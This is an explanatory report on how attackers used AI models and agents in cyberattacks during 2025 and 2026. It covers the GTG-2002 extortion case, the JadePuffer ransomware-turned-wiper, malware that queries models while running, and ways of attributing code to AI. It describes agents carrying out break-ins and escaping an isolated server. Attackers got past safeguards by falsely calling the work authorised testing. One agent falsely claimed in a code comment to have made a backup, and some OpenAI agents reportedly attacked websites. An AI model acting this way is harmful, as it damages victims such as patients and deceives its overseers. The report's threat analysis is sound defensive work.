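In a laboratory test, researchers found that a model could carry out the main stages of a ransomware attack, from examining the files on a machine to writing the ransom demand. The code varied between runs, which could make it harder for antivirus software to recognise.

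During their work, the researchers uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malicious code. The security firm ESET found it there in August 2025, named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known ransomware powered by AI. ESET had not seen anyone use it in an attack and later acknowledged that it was the university's prototype.

The prototype showed that the idea could work with the freely available models of 2025, which were much weaker than today's. It did not test whether a model could break into a network, because the researchers ran it on machines they controlled. Investigators have since found an agent running ransomware in a real attack.

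### Whether models help novices

A model that can complete an attack by itself might let a beginner do the same, but only if the beginner can obtain the model, give it access to a target and tell when it has gone wrong. The most direct way to measure this is a controlled trial that gives AI help to randomly chosen participants.

In a RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues, participants generally struggled even with AI tools, and the benefit from those tools was not statistically significant.

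The trial was too small to detect modest effects. With its 157 participants split into groups of 78 and 79, and a completion rate of about one half, the margin of error for the difference would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{78} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{79}} \approx 0.16$$

or 16 percentage points. Novices made up only some of the participants, so the margin for them was wider still. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that AI gave them no help.

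RAND has since concluded that the trial's models are out of date. In June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people and found that the AI of April 2026 made attack skills much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without expertise. This inference is reasonable if an agent can do what the participants could not. But the comparison does not show how well a novice would direct an agent, or whether the novice would notice its mistakes.

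A hacking competition suggests that expertise still matters. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents under human oversight and 958 did not. The teams with AI completed significantly more challenges. However, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the gains went to experienced teams, while less skilled teams had weaker outcomes.

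The competition teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The RAND trial is therefore better evidence of cause and effect, but its participants used commercial models that sometimes refused requests, and none had the agents of late 2026. Neither the trial nor the competition measured how much a novice could do with one of those agents and no safeguards.

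## What AI companies saw in their own records

Real attackers have used commercial models with at least some safeguards on, and the companies that run those models have records of what the attackers did. When someone uses a model through a company's service, the company receives every request and sends every reply. It also knows which account sent each request and can look at what else that account has done.

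When someone uses a chatbot to write malicious code, the company's record usually ends with the code itself, so the company can't tell whether anyone ran it. A coding agent leaves a fuller record because the results it reads after each step also pass through the company's systems. If an agent copies files from a clinic's server and sorts them, the company may be able to see much of the theft.

The company still can't see what happened at the clinic afterwards, such as whether staff noticed or had to cancel appointments. It can't see work done on a competitor's model either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers rarely stick to one platform and may use different models at different points in an operation. The record can also be misleading, because an agent may wrongly report that it succeeded, and the attacker may have used someone else's stolen login.

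### The extortion case of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The case, which Anthropic calls GTG-2002, potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

| Stage | What Claude Code did | Outcome |
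|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses | Possible ways in, sorted by country and technology |
| Getting in | Helped to collect passwords and explore networks during live break-ins | Access to important internal systems |
| Avoiding detection | Wrote malicious code, disguised it, and tried again when a disguise failed | Tools meant to get past security software |
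| Exfiltration | Copied out and organised data from several victims | Thousands of personal records, including medical ones |
| Extortion | Analysed victims' finances, suggested ransoms and wrote the demands | Demands for Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours |

The demands ranged from about $75,000 to over $500,000. The criminal did not encrypt anything. Claude also planned other ways to make money, such as selling the data to other criminals or blackmailing the individuals named in it. At a healthcare provider, those individuals could be patients, but Anthropic does not report that the criminal blackmailed any.

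The human set the goal and gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, which listed preferred methods and falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Within those instructions, the model helped decide how to enter networks, which data to take and how to word the threats. Anthropic concludes that one person with an agent can now have the impact of a criminal team. That is plausible given the number of victims, but the company does not show how often the human corrected the agent or chose the next step. The sample outputs in the report are simulations, so they can't show this either.

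The report also does not mention Claude refusing anything. According to one of the simulated examples, the criminal had bypassed safety measures, so there may have been some resistance, but the report gives no details.

Anthropic's investigators found the case by actively looking for misuse, which the company calls "ad hoc threat hunting". Its routine checks in mid-2025 had apparently not stopped a month of break-ins. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity, and added another detection method to its standard checks. It also gave partners technical indicators, which are traces such as internet addresses that help others recognise the same attacker.

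Anthropic reports that the criminal took patient information and that more than one healthcare provider was affected, but does not name or count the providers. They could be hospitals, small clinics or other businesses. The criminal looked for weak systems exposed to the internet, so probably chose these providers because they were easy to reach rather than because they treated patients. Anthropic does not say whether any of them paid, had to interrupt care or told their patients about the theft.

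News coverage spread Anthropic's account but did not fill these gaps or independently confirm it. The Japan Times, for example, repeated the count of 17 victims and the range of demands, and attributed both to the company.

### Ransomware from a seller with little skill

The same report describes a seller in Britain, GTG-5004, who used Claude to develop ransomware and had advertised it on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The seller charged from $400 for the basic program to $1,200 for a tool that helped programs avoid detection. The ransomware was designed to encrypt files on a computer and on shared network drives, and to delete the copies that Windows keeps for recovery. In a hospital, shared drives might hold the files a whole department uses.

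According to Anthropic, the seller "appears" to depend on Claude and did not seem able to write the encryption or fix complex faults without it. Anthropic hedges because a company can see that a user asked for help with everything, but a capable programmer might do the same to save time.

If Anthropic is right, this seller is an exception to Hughes and colleagues' finding that unskilled forum users gained little from AI. One exception does not overturn their much larger study, but a seller matters more than an ordinary user because each customer can run an attack without using a model. Anthropic does not report how many copies the seller sold or identify any victims.

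A Russian-speaking developer used Claude to write malicious code that could take screenshots and steal data. Within two hours of Claude writing the code, samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site. The uploads came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine, which suggests that someone may already have been using the code against victims.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a suspected state-sponsored campaign, which it calls GTG-1002. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study, describes how the attackers connected Claude Code to security-testing tools and let it operate them. The agent searched for weaknesses, broke in, moved through networks and took data, deciding for itself what to do next and what to collect. The attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in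 several countries. The study does not mention hospitals or refusals.

Guru and colleagues compare the GTG-1002 campaign with 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27 squared). Guru and colleagues conclude that the campaign stood out because its agent could link many ordinary steps without waiting for a person.

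About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, mainly malicious code, while only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 therefore belong to a small minority of known misuse.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. This does not mean that the damage rose by the same proportion. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so an attack with no impact scores zero. Guru and colleagues add theirs: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact. Suppose that an account scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0 on these, and that all three count equally. The two methods give

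$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0 = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.8+0.9+0}{3} \approx 0.57$$

Adding makes sense for a company that wants to catch an attacker before there is a victim, but it also means the average score can rise while the number of victims stays the same. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which probably favours active users with long records.

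### Reports from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations in sectors that included healthcare. They had agents search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. The group took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency. Anthropic does not report a successful break-in at a healthcare organisation, so the group may only have probed systems in that sector.

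In another case, a single French-speaking hacktivist (someone who breaks into systems for political reasons) used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. They then built a search service on the dark web where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement. Its tens of millions of records included national health identifiers, apparently from earlier data breaches.

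The hacktivist also tampered with a victim's backups, so that restoring them would infect the system again. No hospital was involved, but the same tactic could badly delay a hospital's recovery, because staff would have to check the backups before using them to restore patient records.

In a third set of cases, people suspected of belonging to the criminal group ShinyHunters stole data and threatened to publish it. One of them used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software supplier and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Hospitals depend on outside suppliers, so a similar attack could expose patient data without breaching a hospital's own network.

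Google can see more than its own model's records because it also investigates break-ins at other organisations. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who planned to use a previously unknown software flaw against many victims at once. Google helped the software's maker respond and may have prevented the attack. Google is highly confident that an AI model helped find and exploit the flaw, because the code was written in a textbook style and included an invented severity score, but it doesn't believe the model was Gemini. The company that provided the model may have had a record of the requests, but Google had to infer AI use from the finished code.

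SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) summarises later findings from Google. A group called TeamPCP used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. Google also reported that a group linked to China spied for years on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America, but the article does not state that the spies used AI.

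OpenAI's 2026 reports contain less about malicious code. The case studies in its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), mostly concern scams and covert influence. *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) describes a more relevant case, in which OpenAI banned accounts that were trying to develop programs for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminals, who had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

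In its September report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage campaign that mainly targeted governments, diplomats and drone makers, not hospitals. The attackers took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach guests' devices, and used AI agents to rebuild their malicious code whenever security products detected it. Anthropic notes that Microsoft described the same method of theft and delivery in July.

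### What the reports reveal about refusals

Most of these accounts don't mention whether the model refused.

| Case | Account | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion (GTG-2002) | Anthropic | None mentioned |
| Ransomware seller (GTG-5004) | Anthropic | None mentioned |
| Espionage campaign (GTG-1002) | Guru and colleagues | None mentioned |
| Chinese-speaking group, hacktivist, ShinyHunters and Russian espionage | Anthropic | None mentioned |
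| Planned mass attack | Google | Unknown, since the model was probably not Google's |
| Theft of login details by TeamPCP | SecurityWeek | None mentioned |
| Russian-speaking criminals using ChatGPT | IT Brew (2025) | ChatGPT refused clearly malicious requests |

If a report doesn't mention refusals, the model may never have refused, or the company may have left the refusals out. Even a complete count from these cases would not show how well refusals work in general, because the reports overrepresent users whom refusals failed to stop. Someone who gives up after the first refusal never runs an attack and is unlikely to become a case study.

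Users may continue an influence operation after a model refuses to help, as happened in two cases. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations* reports that ChatGPT refused, but that the campaign went ahead anyway and ChatGPT later polished a report on it. In a case from the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants. Being named could have led security forces to act against them. The user continued the operation with claims from anonymous sources, but the refusal may have protected the people the user wanted to name.

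Anthropic reported in September that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and that the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well explain the result, but attackers also had less time with these models, since Fable 5 came out in June and was offline for more than two weeks. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed.

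### Bans and shared warning signs

A company that finds an attacker usually bans the account, improves its detection and warns others. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. This figure cannot be compared with Anthropic's 832 accounts, because one network can control many accounts and each company counted only part of what it found.

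In October 2024, a North Korean group opened four accounts with Anthropic. Automatic checks recognised internet addresses and domains from earlier reports by Google and the security firm Silent Push, and banned two of the accounts before anyone had sent a request. The group abandoned the other two. These reports let Anthropic act without having to judge any requests, but the ban did not end the wider campaign. Anthropic cites outside research showing that the campaign went on to compromise more than 140 victims.

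Other attackers took much longer to identify. A Chinese group used Claude against Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems for nine months before Anthropic identified the group. By then it appeared to have broken into several major targets.

Stolen access makes bans less effective. Software developers connect to a model with an API key, a kind of password that identifies the account to charge. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign using only other people's keys, and the suspected ShinyHunters members used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The activity appears under the name of the key's real owner, who may also have to pay for it. Cancelling the key stops the attacker from using it, but the attacker can continue with another stolen key.

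Stolen keys also weaken the checks that companies use to decide which customers may do sensitive security work. If a hospital's security team had a verified account, someone who stole its key might gain the team's permissions. A hospital should protect its AI keys as carefully as its passwords.

### Reasons for doubt and the companies' reply

An AI company decides which cases to publish and how to describe them. It can benefit from describing a frightening threat, particularly if it also sells protection, and from reporting that it caught the attacker. In November 2026, Google released its latest threat report and, on the same day, published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense*, which describes a shift to autonomous attacks and promotes Google's defence product. Anthropic also sells a security product, Claude Security.

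A company's published reports can also miss serious incidents, either because the company left them out or because it did not know about them. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes outside researchers who found undisclosed attacks by OpenAI's agents on Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico. These attacks were not cases of customers misusing a model.

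The published cases are also difficult to check. Anthropic did not name the victims of GTG-2002, so outside researchers can't ask them what happened. Because it anonymised the data on the 832 accounts, they can't repeat the analysis or look for cases that contradict its findings.

Companies have reached different conclusions about how much has changed. In August 2025, Anthropic described the use of AI in GTG-2002 as unprecedented. Two months later, OpenAI saw no evidence that attackers were using its models to produce novel offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that in February 2026 Google saw no fundamental shift among state-backed groups. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April Google had not yet widely observed fully agentic attacks on a mass scale.

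By November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had the subtitle *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. These positions are partly compatible, because an agent can run one alarming campaign without such campaigns being common, and old methods can do more damage when an agent applies them to dozens of victims at once. Anthropic writes that the attacks in its September report were familiar but their cost had changed.

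Anthropic partly admits to the charge of selective reporting, stating that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. It argues that it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services, and that other developers, governments and defenders can use the findings. There is also an obvious reason to withhold victims' names when a criminal is threatening to publish their data.

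heise online's *Threat report* remarks on how bluntly Anthropic described the harmful uses of its own product. Anthropic disclosed that its model helped to extort healthcare providers and that a group used it for nine months before being caught. These admissions are more credible than claims about how well the new safeguards work, because they count against the company's interests.

Outside evidence supports a few of the cases. The Russian-speaking developer's code appeared on VirusTotal, and Microsoft described the method behind the hotel Wi-Fi attacks. Anthropic's September report lists internet addresses and domains that several of the attackers used. A hospital's security team can search its logs for these to check whether the same people have tried to get in.

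## What investigators found on attacked systems

Investigators who examine the attacked computers see the programs left behind, the files that changed and often the time of each action. They can sometimes establish whether malicious code ran and what it damaged, which AI companies' records rarely show. But unlike those companies, investigators usually can't see what the attacker asked a model to do, so they have to infer from the evidence on the computers whether a model was involved.

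Attackers have used models in different ways. Some had a model write a program in advance, then used the program like any other. Some programs contact a model while running. In other attacks, an agent chose and carried out many of the steps itself.

### Signs that a model wrote the code

The most familiar sign that a model wrote the code is its comments, which are notes in a program that the computer ignores. People seldom annotate a command they will use only once, but models often do. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026), who directs threat research at the security firm Sysdig, describes an attack in which the comments explained why the attacker had chosen certain databases to destroy.

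Comments in malicious code can easily mislead investigators about whether a language model wrote it. Careful programmers write comments too, and an attacker may copy a well-annotated program from a tutorial. Someone who wants to hide a model's involvement can delete the comments, and compiling the program also removes them.

Needless fallbacks are another sign that a language model wrote the code. A fallback is a second method that a program tries if the first fails. A model that can't see the target machine may write fallbacks for problems that could never occur there, but a human who writes software for many different machines has good reason to do the same.

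Models also tend to fill gaps with placeholder names and sample values they were trained on, but people copy the same samples from manuals. The ransom note in Clark's case contained a Bitcoin address that appears throughout developer documentation as an example. The model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case a victim who paid would have sent the money to a stranger. But the address works and has received about 46 bitcoin, so it may belong to the attacker. Clark could not tell which explanation was right.

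The speed of correction is stronger evidence. If an attacker's command fails and a repaired version arrives seconds later, a person probably did not read the error and write the repair. A prepared script can also switch quickly to another method, so speed counts as evidence only if the repair fits the particular failure. Investigators need a timed record of the attack to see this, which a finished program does not provide. They also cannot tell from the speed who chose the victim.

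How much a sign should change an investigator's mind depends on how often people leave it too:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{model})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{human})}$$

Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4) that a model wrote a program. If thorough comments appear in 80% of model-written programs and 20% of human-written ones, finding them raises the probability to 50% (odds of 1 to 1). If needless fallbacks are three times as common in model-written code, finding them too raises it to 75% (odds of 3 to 1).

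The second step assumes that the two signs are independent. They probably aren't, because a cautious human programmer is likely to write both comments and fallbacks. The real probability would then be below 75%.

Even if investigators correctly infer that an attacker used a language model, they may not learn much about the attacker. Many honest programmers now use models, so the attacker may simply work the same way and still have the skill to write the program alone.

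### Programs written beforehand

In early 2026, IBM's security researchers found a program they named Slopoly while investigating a ransomware attack. The attackers had used it to keep access to a server for more than a week. IBM concluded from the program's extensive comments, error handling and clear variable names that a language model had probably written it, but could not identify the model.

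A comment in Slopoly described the program as polymorphic, meaning that it could change its own code to avoid detection, but the program could not do this. Investigators therefore have to test what a program does, even when its comments explain it in plain English.

Slopoly performed one fairly ordinary task in an attack that people ran. A model may have saved them some time, but the code does not show that they needed its help.

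Trend Micro, another security firm, analysed AI-generated backdoors from two campaigns. Backdoors are programs that let an attacker back into a system. In one campaign, the attacker also used an agent that sent instructions to Claude and ran commands based on the replies. A single attack can therefore combine programs written in advance with an agent that acts during the break-in.

Trend Micro found some overlap between the two campaigns but tracked them separately because the overlap might have been a coincidence. Model-written code makes such judgements harder. Investigators often link attacks by similarities in the code, and unconnected attackers who ask the same model for similar programs may get similar code.

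Some model-written attack code doesn't work. *LLMs & Ransomware*, an analysis by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, describes an alarm in December 2025 over a supposed exploit for a newly disclosed flaw. Researchers found that a model had written the exploit and that it did not work. Defenders still lost time examining it before they could dismiss it.

### Programs that query a model while running

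A program can contain an instruction in ordinary language instead of some of its malicious code. When the program runs, it sends the instruction to a model and executes the code or commands it receives. The New York University prototype worked this way, so its code varied between runs.

Malware that sends instructions to a language model as it runs leaves unusually good evidence. An investigator who recovers the program can read the instructions and may find the API key it uses to access the model. The company that runs the model can cancel the key, and a hospital can block connections to the service. Neither measure works if the model runs on a machine the attacker controls.

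In November 2025, Google described five malicious programs that used AI or tried to mislead it.

| Program | Use of AI | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PromptFlux | Asked Google's Gemini to rewrite its code to avoid antivirus software | Experimental |
| PromptSteal | Asked an open-weight model for commands to collect documents and system details | Russian state-backed hackers had used it against Ukraine |
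| QuietVault | Used AI tools on the victim's machine to search for secrets | Attackers had used it |
| FruitShell | Contained text meant to mislead security products that use AI | Attackers had used it |
| PromptLock | Had a model write ransomware code during the attack | The New York University prototype |

FruitShell doesn't belong with the others, since it tried to fool a defender's model and did not ask one for help.

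QuietVault needs no API key of its own because, according to SentinelLABS, it uses AI tools already on the computer. It prompts them to search for cryptocurrency wallets and sensitive settings, then copies out the results by ordinary means. A model can recognise a sensitive file from its meaning, even when a search for fixed words might miss it. If a hospital gives an AI assistant broad access to its files, an intruder might use the assistant to find patient records in the same way.

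SentinelLABS also found MalTerminal, which used a commercial model to write either ransomware or a program for controlling the victim's computer. Remnants in the code strongly suggested that a security researcher or company had made it. Researchers made PromptLock, so the two programs show that ransomware can query a model, but not that criminals were using such ransomware.

### JadePuffer's first attack

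In July 2026, Clark reported what Sysdig considers the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by an agent. Sysdig named the operator JadePuffer.

| Stage | What the agent did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Used a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications | Could run code on an internet-facing server |
| Searching | Looked for passwords, cloud and AI service keys, and cryptocurrency wallets | Collected login details and user records |
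| Exploring | Checked which other services the server could reach | Found more login details in a file store |
| Keeping access | Made the server contact the attacker every 30 minutes | A lasting connection |
| Reaching the target | Logged in to a separate production database with full administrator rights | Control of the database |
| Taking over | Gave itself an administrator account on a linked settings service | Working access after one failed attempt |
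| Encryption | Encrypted 1,342 configuration items and deleted the originals and their history | Settings that nobody could read |
| Extortion | Left a demand for Bitcoin and a contact address | No payment reported |
| Destruction | Deleted whole databases | Further loss of data |

Langflow's developers had already fixed the flaw, so an up-to-date server would have blocked the agent's way in. The US government had listed the flaw in May 2025 as one that attackers were using. The attack on the settings service relied on another weakness, from 2021, and a default security setting that had been public since 2020.

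The encrypted items were settings that programs need to run and to find each other. Losing them can stop a service even if its main data is intact. At a hospital, for example, the booking program might be unable to find the patient database.

Clark's best evidence for an agent is the repair of a faulty administrator account. The agent created the account, tried to log in 12 seconds later and failed. After another 12 seconds, it tested two possible explanations at once. It then identified the likely fault in how it had stored the password, deleted the account and correctly created a new one, 31 seconds after the failed login. The next login worked.

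Other repairs matched the cause of the failure. When links to other data prevented the agent from deleting a database, its next command temporarily removed that protection. When a service replied in an unexpected format, the agent read the new format. Sysdig captured more than 600 distinct pieces of code from the operation. A fixed script could not easily have produced so many specific responses.

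The agent also read ordinary text on the target and acted on its meaning. Sysdig saw this again in sessions weeks apart. A scanner that searches for fixed patterns would not have understood the text, though a person would have.

Each sign has another possible explanation, but together they are strong evidence of an agent. A human attacker would have had to repeatedly write heavily annotated throwaway code and diagnose unfamiliar errors within seconds.

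### Why it was a wiper

JadePuffer left a ransom note demanding payment to restore the data. But the agent's code generated a random key, displayed it once, and neither saved it nor sent it to the attacker. Clark therefore concludes that the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying, which makes the program a wiper.

This argument has a small gap. The agent could evidently read the results of many of its commands, since it corrected its mistakes. If the displayed key reached the agent in the same way, a copy might survive in the operator's session records. Clark had no access to those records and reports no sign of a copy.

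The later deletions strengthen the case for this classification, because the agent removed entire databases, which no key can restore. The agent wrote in a code comment that it had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this. The agent may have invented the backup, or planned one and never made it.

The ransom note may also have overstated the strength of the encryption, because the database uses a shorter key by default than the note claimed. Even the shorter key would be impractical to guess, so the difference would not have helped the victim.

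The loss of the key could have been a mistake, though the harm to the victim is the same either way. An attacker who wants to be paid has a reason to keep the key, because victims are less likely to pay someone known for not restoring data.

### What a human still had to do

Somebody had to set up the agent, give it a goal, pay for or steal access to a model, and provide the servers it reported to. A person would probably also have had to answer the victim's emails and collect the money.

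The database login is another reason to doubt that the agent did everything. Sysdig did not see the agent find the administrator password in the victim's systems, and the password's origin is unknown. The operator may have supplied it, perhaps after buying it or stealing it in an earlier attack, which would mean a human did one of the most important parts of the break-in.

Clark also could not see the agent's standing instructions, which might have contained a detailed plan or only a general aim. The evidence therefore shows that an agent carried out the steps and fixed its errors, but not how much of the strategy it devised.

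The account comes entirely from Sysdig, which sells products for detecting attacks like this one. Clark did not name the victim or the model. The figure of 1,342 items also appears in the agent's revised ransom note, and the agent's claims about its own success need checking.

The first server may have been a decoy of the kind security firms set up to watch attackers. Clark refers to text "planted" on the target and to a file stored "inside the jail", a term for a closed-off environment. A decoy would also explain how Sysdig recorded the operation in such detail. Clark describes the database as a separate production server, so the damage could still be real even if the first server was a decoy.

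### JadePuffer's return

JadePuffer came back to the same Langflow server after Sysdig published its findings. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, describes a much better organised attack.

| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption tool | Short scripts and the database's own functions | A compiled ransomware program called EncForge |
| Data at risk | One database server | About 180 types of file across a whole machine |
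| Key | Displayed once, then lost | Encrypted so that the attacker could recover it |
| AI systems | Searched for keys to AI services | Targeted trained models and their data |
| Tracking | None seen | A label for each campaign |

The change in the handling of the key turned a wiper into working ransomware. EncForge encrypts the files with a key K, and then encrypts K with a public key that the attacker built into the program:

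$$C = E_K(\text{files}), \qquad W = E_{\text{public}}(K)$$

The key to the encrypted data is kept as a locked copy that only the attacker's private key can open, so the attacker can restore the data after payment. In the first attack, the victim was left with the encrypted data but no locked copy of the key.

The agent first tried and failed to download EncForge to the Langflow server. It then wrote a series of scripts, each correcting a fault in the one before. In under five and a half minutes, it had a way to escape the isolated part of the server where Langflow ran and reach the underlying machine. The final script did a trial run, started the encryption and counted the encrypted files.

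EncForge targets AI models because they can be expensive to replace. Clark estimates that rebuilding one for business use costs $75,000 to $500,000. The program deletes itself after running. Common security tools did not recognise it at the time, so a hospital whose antivirus software only looked for known files could have missed it.

Sysdig saw no data theft in the second attack, and EncForge has no code for sending files elsewhere, so a victim with good backups would have had little reason to pay. Many other ransomware groups threaten to publish stolen files, and backups do not protect against that.

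The second ransom note used the same contact address as the first. Sysdig had already published the address, so a copycat could have used it, but would have gained nothing by sending victims to someone else. The attacks also came from the same IP address, so they probably had a single operator.

It is less clear whether a model wrote EncForge. The agent's rapid repairs are good evidence of how EncForge was delivered, but a person could have written the program, with or without a model's help. The server still had the same flaw after Sysdig had publicised it, which is another reason to suspect that the server was a decoy. If so, the second attack may have harmed nobody.

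### Agents in other attacks

In the clearest case involving healthcare, the security firm CrowdStrike found that a group working in Spanish and English had compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises an article in WIRED, describes two agents the group used. A "Supervisor" directed the steps of an attack and an "Executor" carried them out, using two Claude models and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

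CrowdStrike saw evidence that the group stole login details and medical records from at least one of the organisations. Nobody has published the victims' names or the number of patients affected. The account mentions no encryption or interruption to care, so the known harm is to patients' privacy.

CrowdStrike studied three other groups in the same investigation. A Chinese-speaking group used an agent to attack government bodies in Brazil and Colombia, and targeted private organisations in several sectors, including healthcare. A person chose the course of action before the agent attacked. The other two groups, one Russian-speaking and one Indonesian-speaking, had less skill and simpler tools.

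CrowdStrike reported that the two less skilled groups still broke into "numerous organizations". *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) quotes the firm's conclusion that engineering complexity is not the main barrier to expanding such campaigns. CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next year.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server that the attacker had taken over. The attacker ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on the server and got past most of the agents' safeguards. HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI’s Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities* reports at least 14 breached organisations.

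These session records are better evidence than comments in a finished program because they contain the attacker's requests as well as the agents' actions. They let OALABS judge how little the attacker needed to know. Fadilpašić (2026) adds in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that the attacker left serious gaps in the operation. The agents supplied skill for the break-ins, but the novice was still bad at staying hidden.

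The case suggests that AI can help novices more than it did in the RAND trial, where it gave them no statistically significant advantage. The two findings are compatible if newer agents help more than the trial's models did, or if most novices still fail and investigators rarely hear of them. A single case can show that a novice can breach 14 organisations, but not how many other novices could.

Attackers have also used agents in larger campaigns. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes the breach of nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit Security found that a small group had used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* reports that a group called CyberCartel used agents against more than 400 financial targets in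 Latin America.

La Nación's *Ciberdelincuentes usaron una herramienta de SpaceX para hackear siete empresas* (2026) reports that criminals used a SpaceX coding assistant to speed up break-ins at seven companies, including an Argentine pharmaceutical distributor.

Spies have used agents on a similar scale. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that combined an agent framework with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports more than 200 targets. Activity from a single control server reached organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days.

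Attackers do not break into every organisation they target. CrowdStrike reported extensive break-ins at two Latin American foreign ministries, a probable one at a third, and another at an interior ministry in the Middle East. Agents can try hundreds of organisations with little effort, so the number of targets may grow much faster than the number of successful attacks.

Investigators made many of these findings because the attackers were careless. All four groups in CrowdStrike's October investigation left their AI systems open on web servers. The spies' control server intermittently exposed its records, and the novice's sessions were on a server that investigators could examine. Attackers who protect their systems are less likely to appear in such reports, so the published cases may understate how skilled the users of these agents are.

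### Counting the reports

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger of cyberattacks in which attackers used, or probably used, AI, listed 289 reports from January 2023 to November 17, 2026.

| Year | Reports | Reports in which AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

The ledger also records how much of each attack the AI carried out. The AI ran the attack on its own in 25 cases, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and assisted a human in 197. The share of reports in which AI performed attack work rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026.

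AI use is "confirmed" in 146 cases, about half. This grade requires a statement from the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator, backed by evidence such as recovered requests. Another 110 cases are "strong", meaning a credible firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as comments. The remaining 33 are "suspected". The grades cover only whether attackers used AI, so a confirmed case may be a failed attack.

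The ledger covers more than malicious code. All five entries for 2023 involve faked voices or faces, as do at least ten of the 27 for 2024. They include attempts to deceive staff at Ferrari and the password company LastPass. A reader interested only in code would have to remove these entries before comparing the years.

The totals count publications, not attacks. An attack enters the ledger only if somebody notices it, recognises that AI was involved and publishes an account:

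$$\text{reports} = \text{attacks} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share recognised as AI} \times \text{share published}$$

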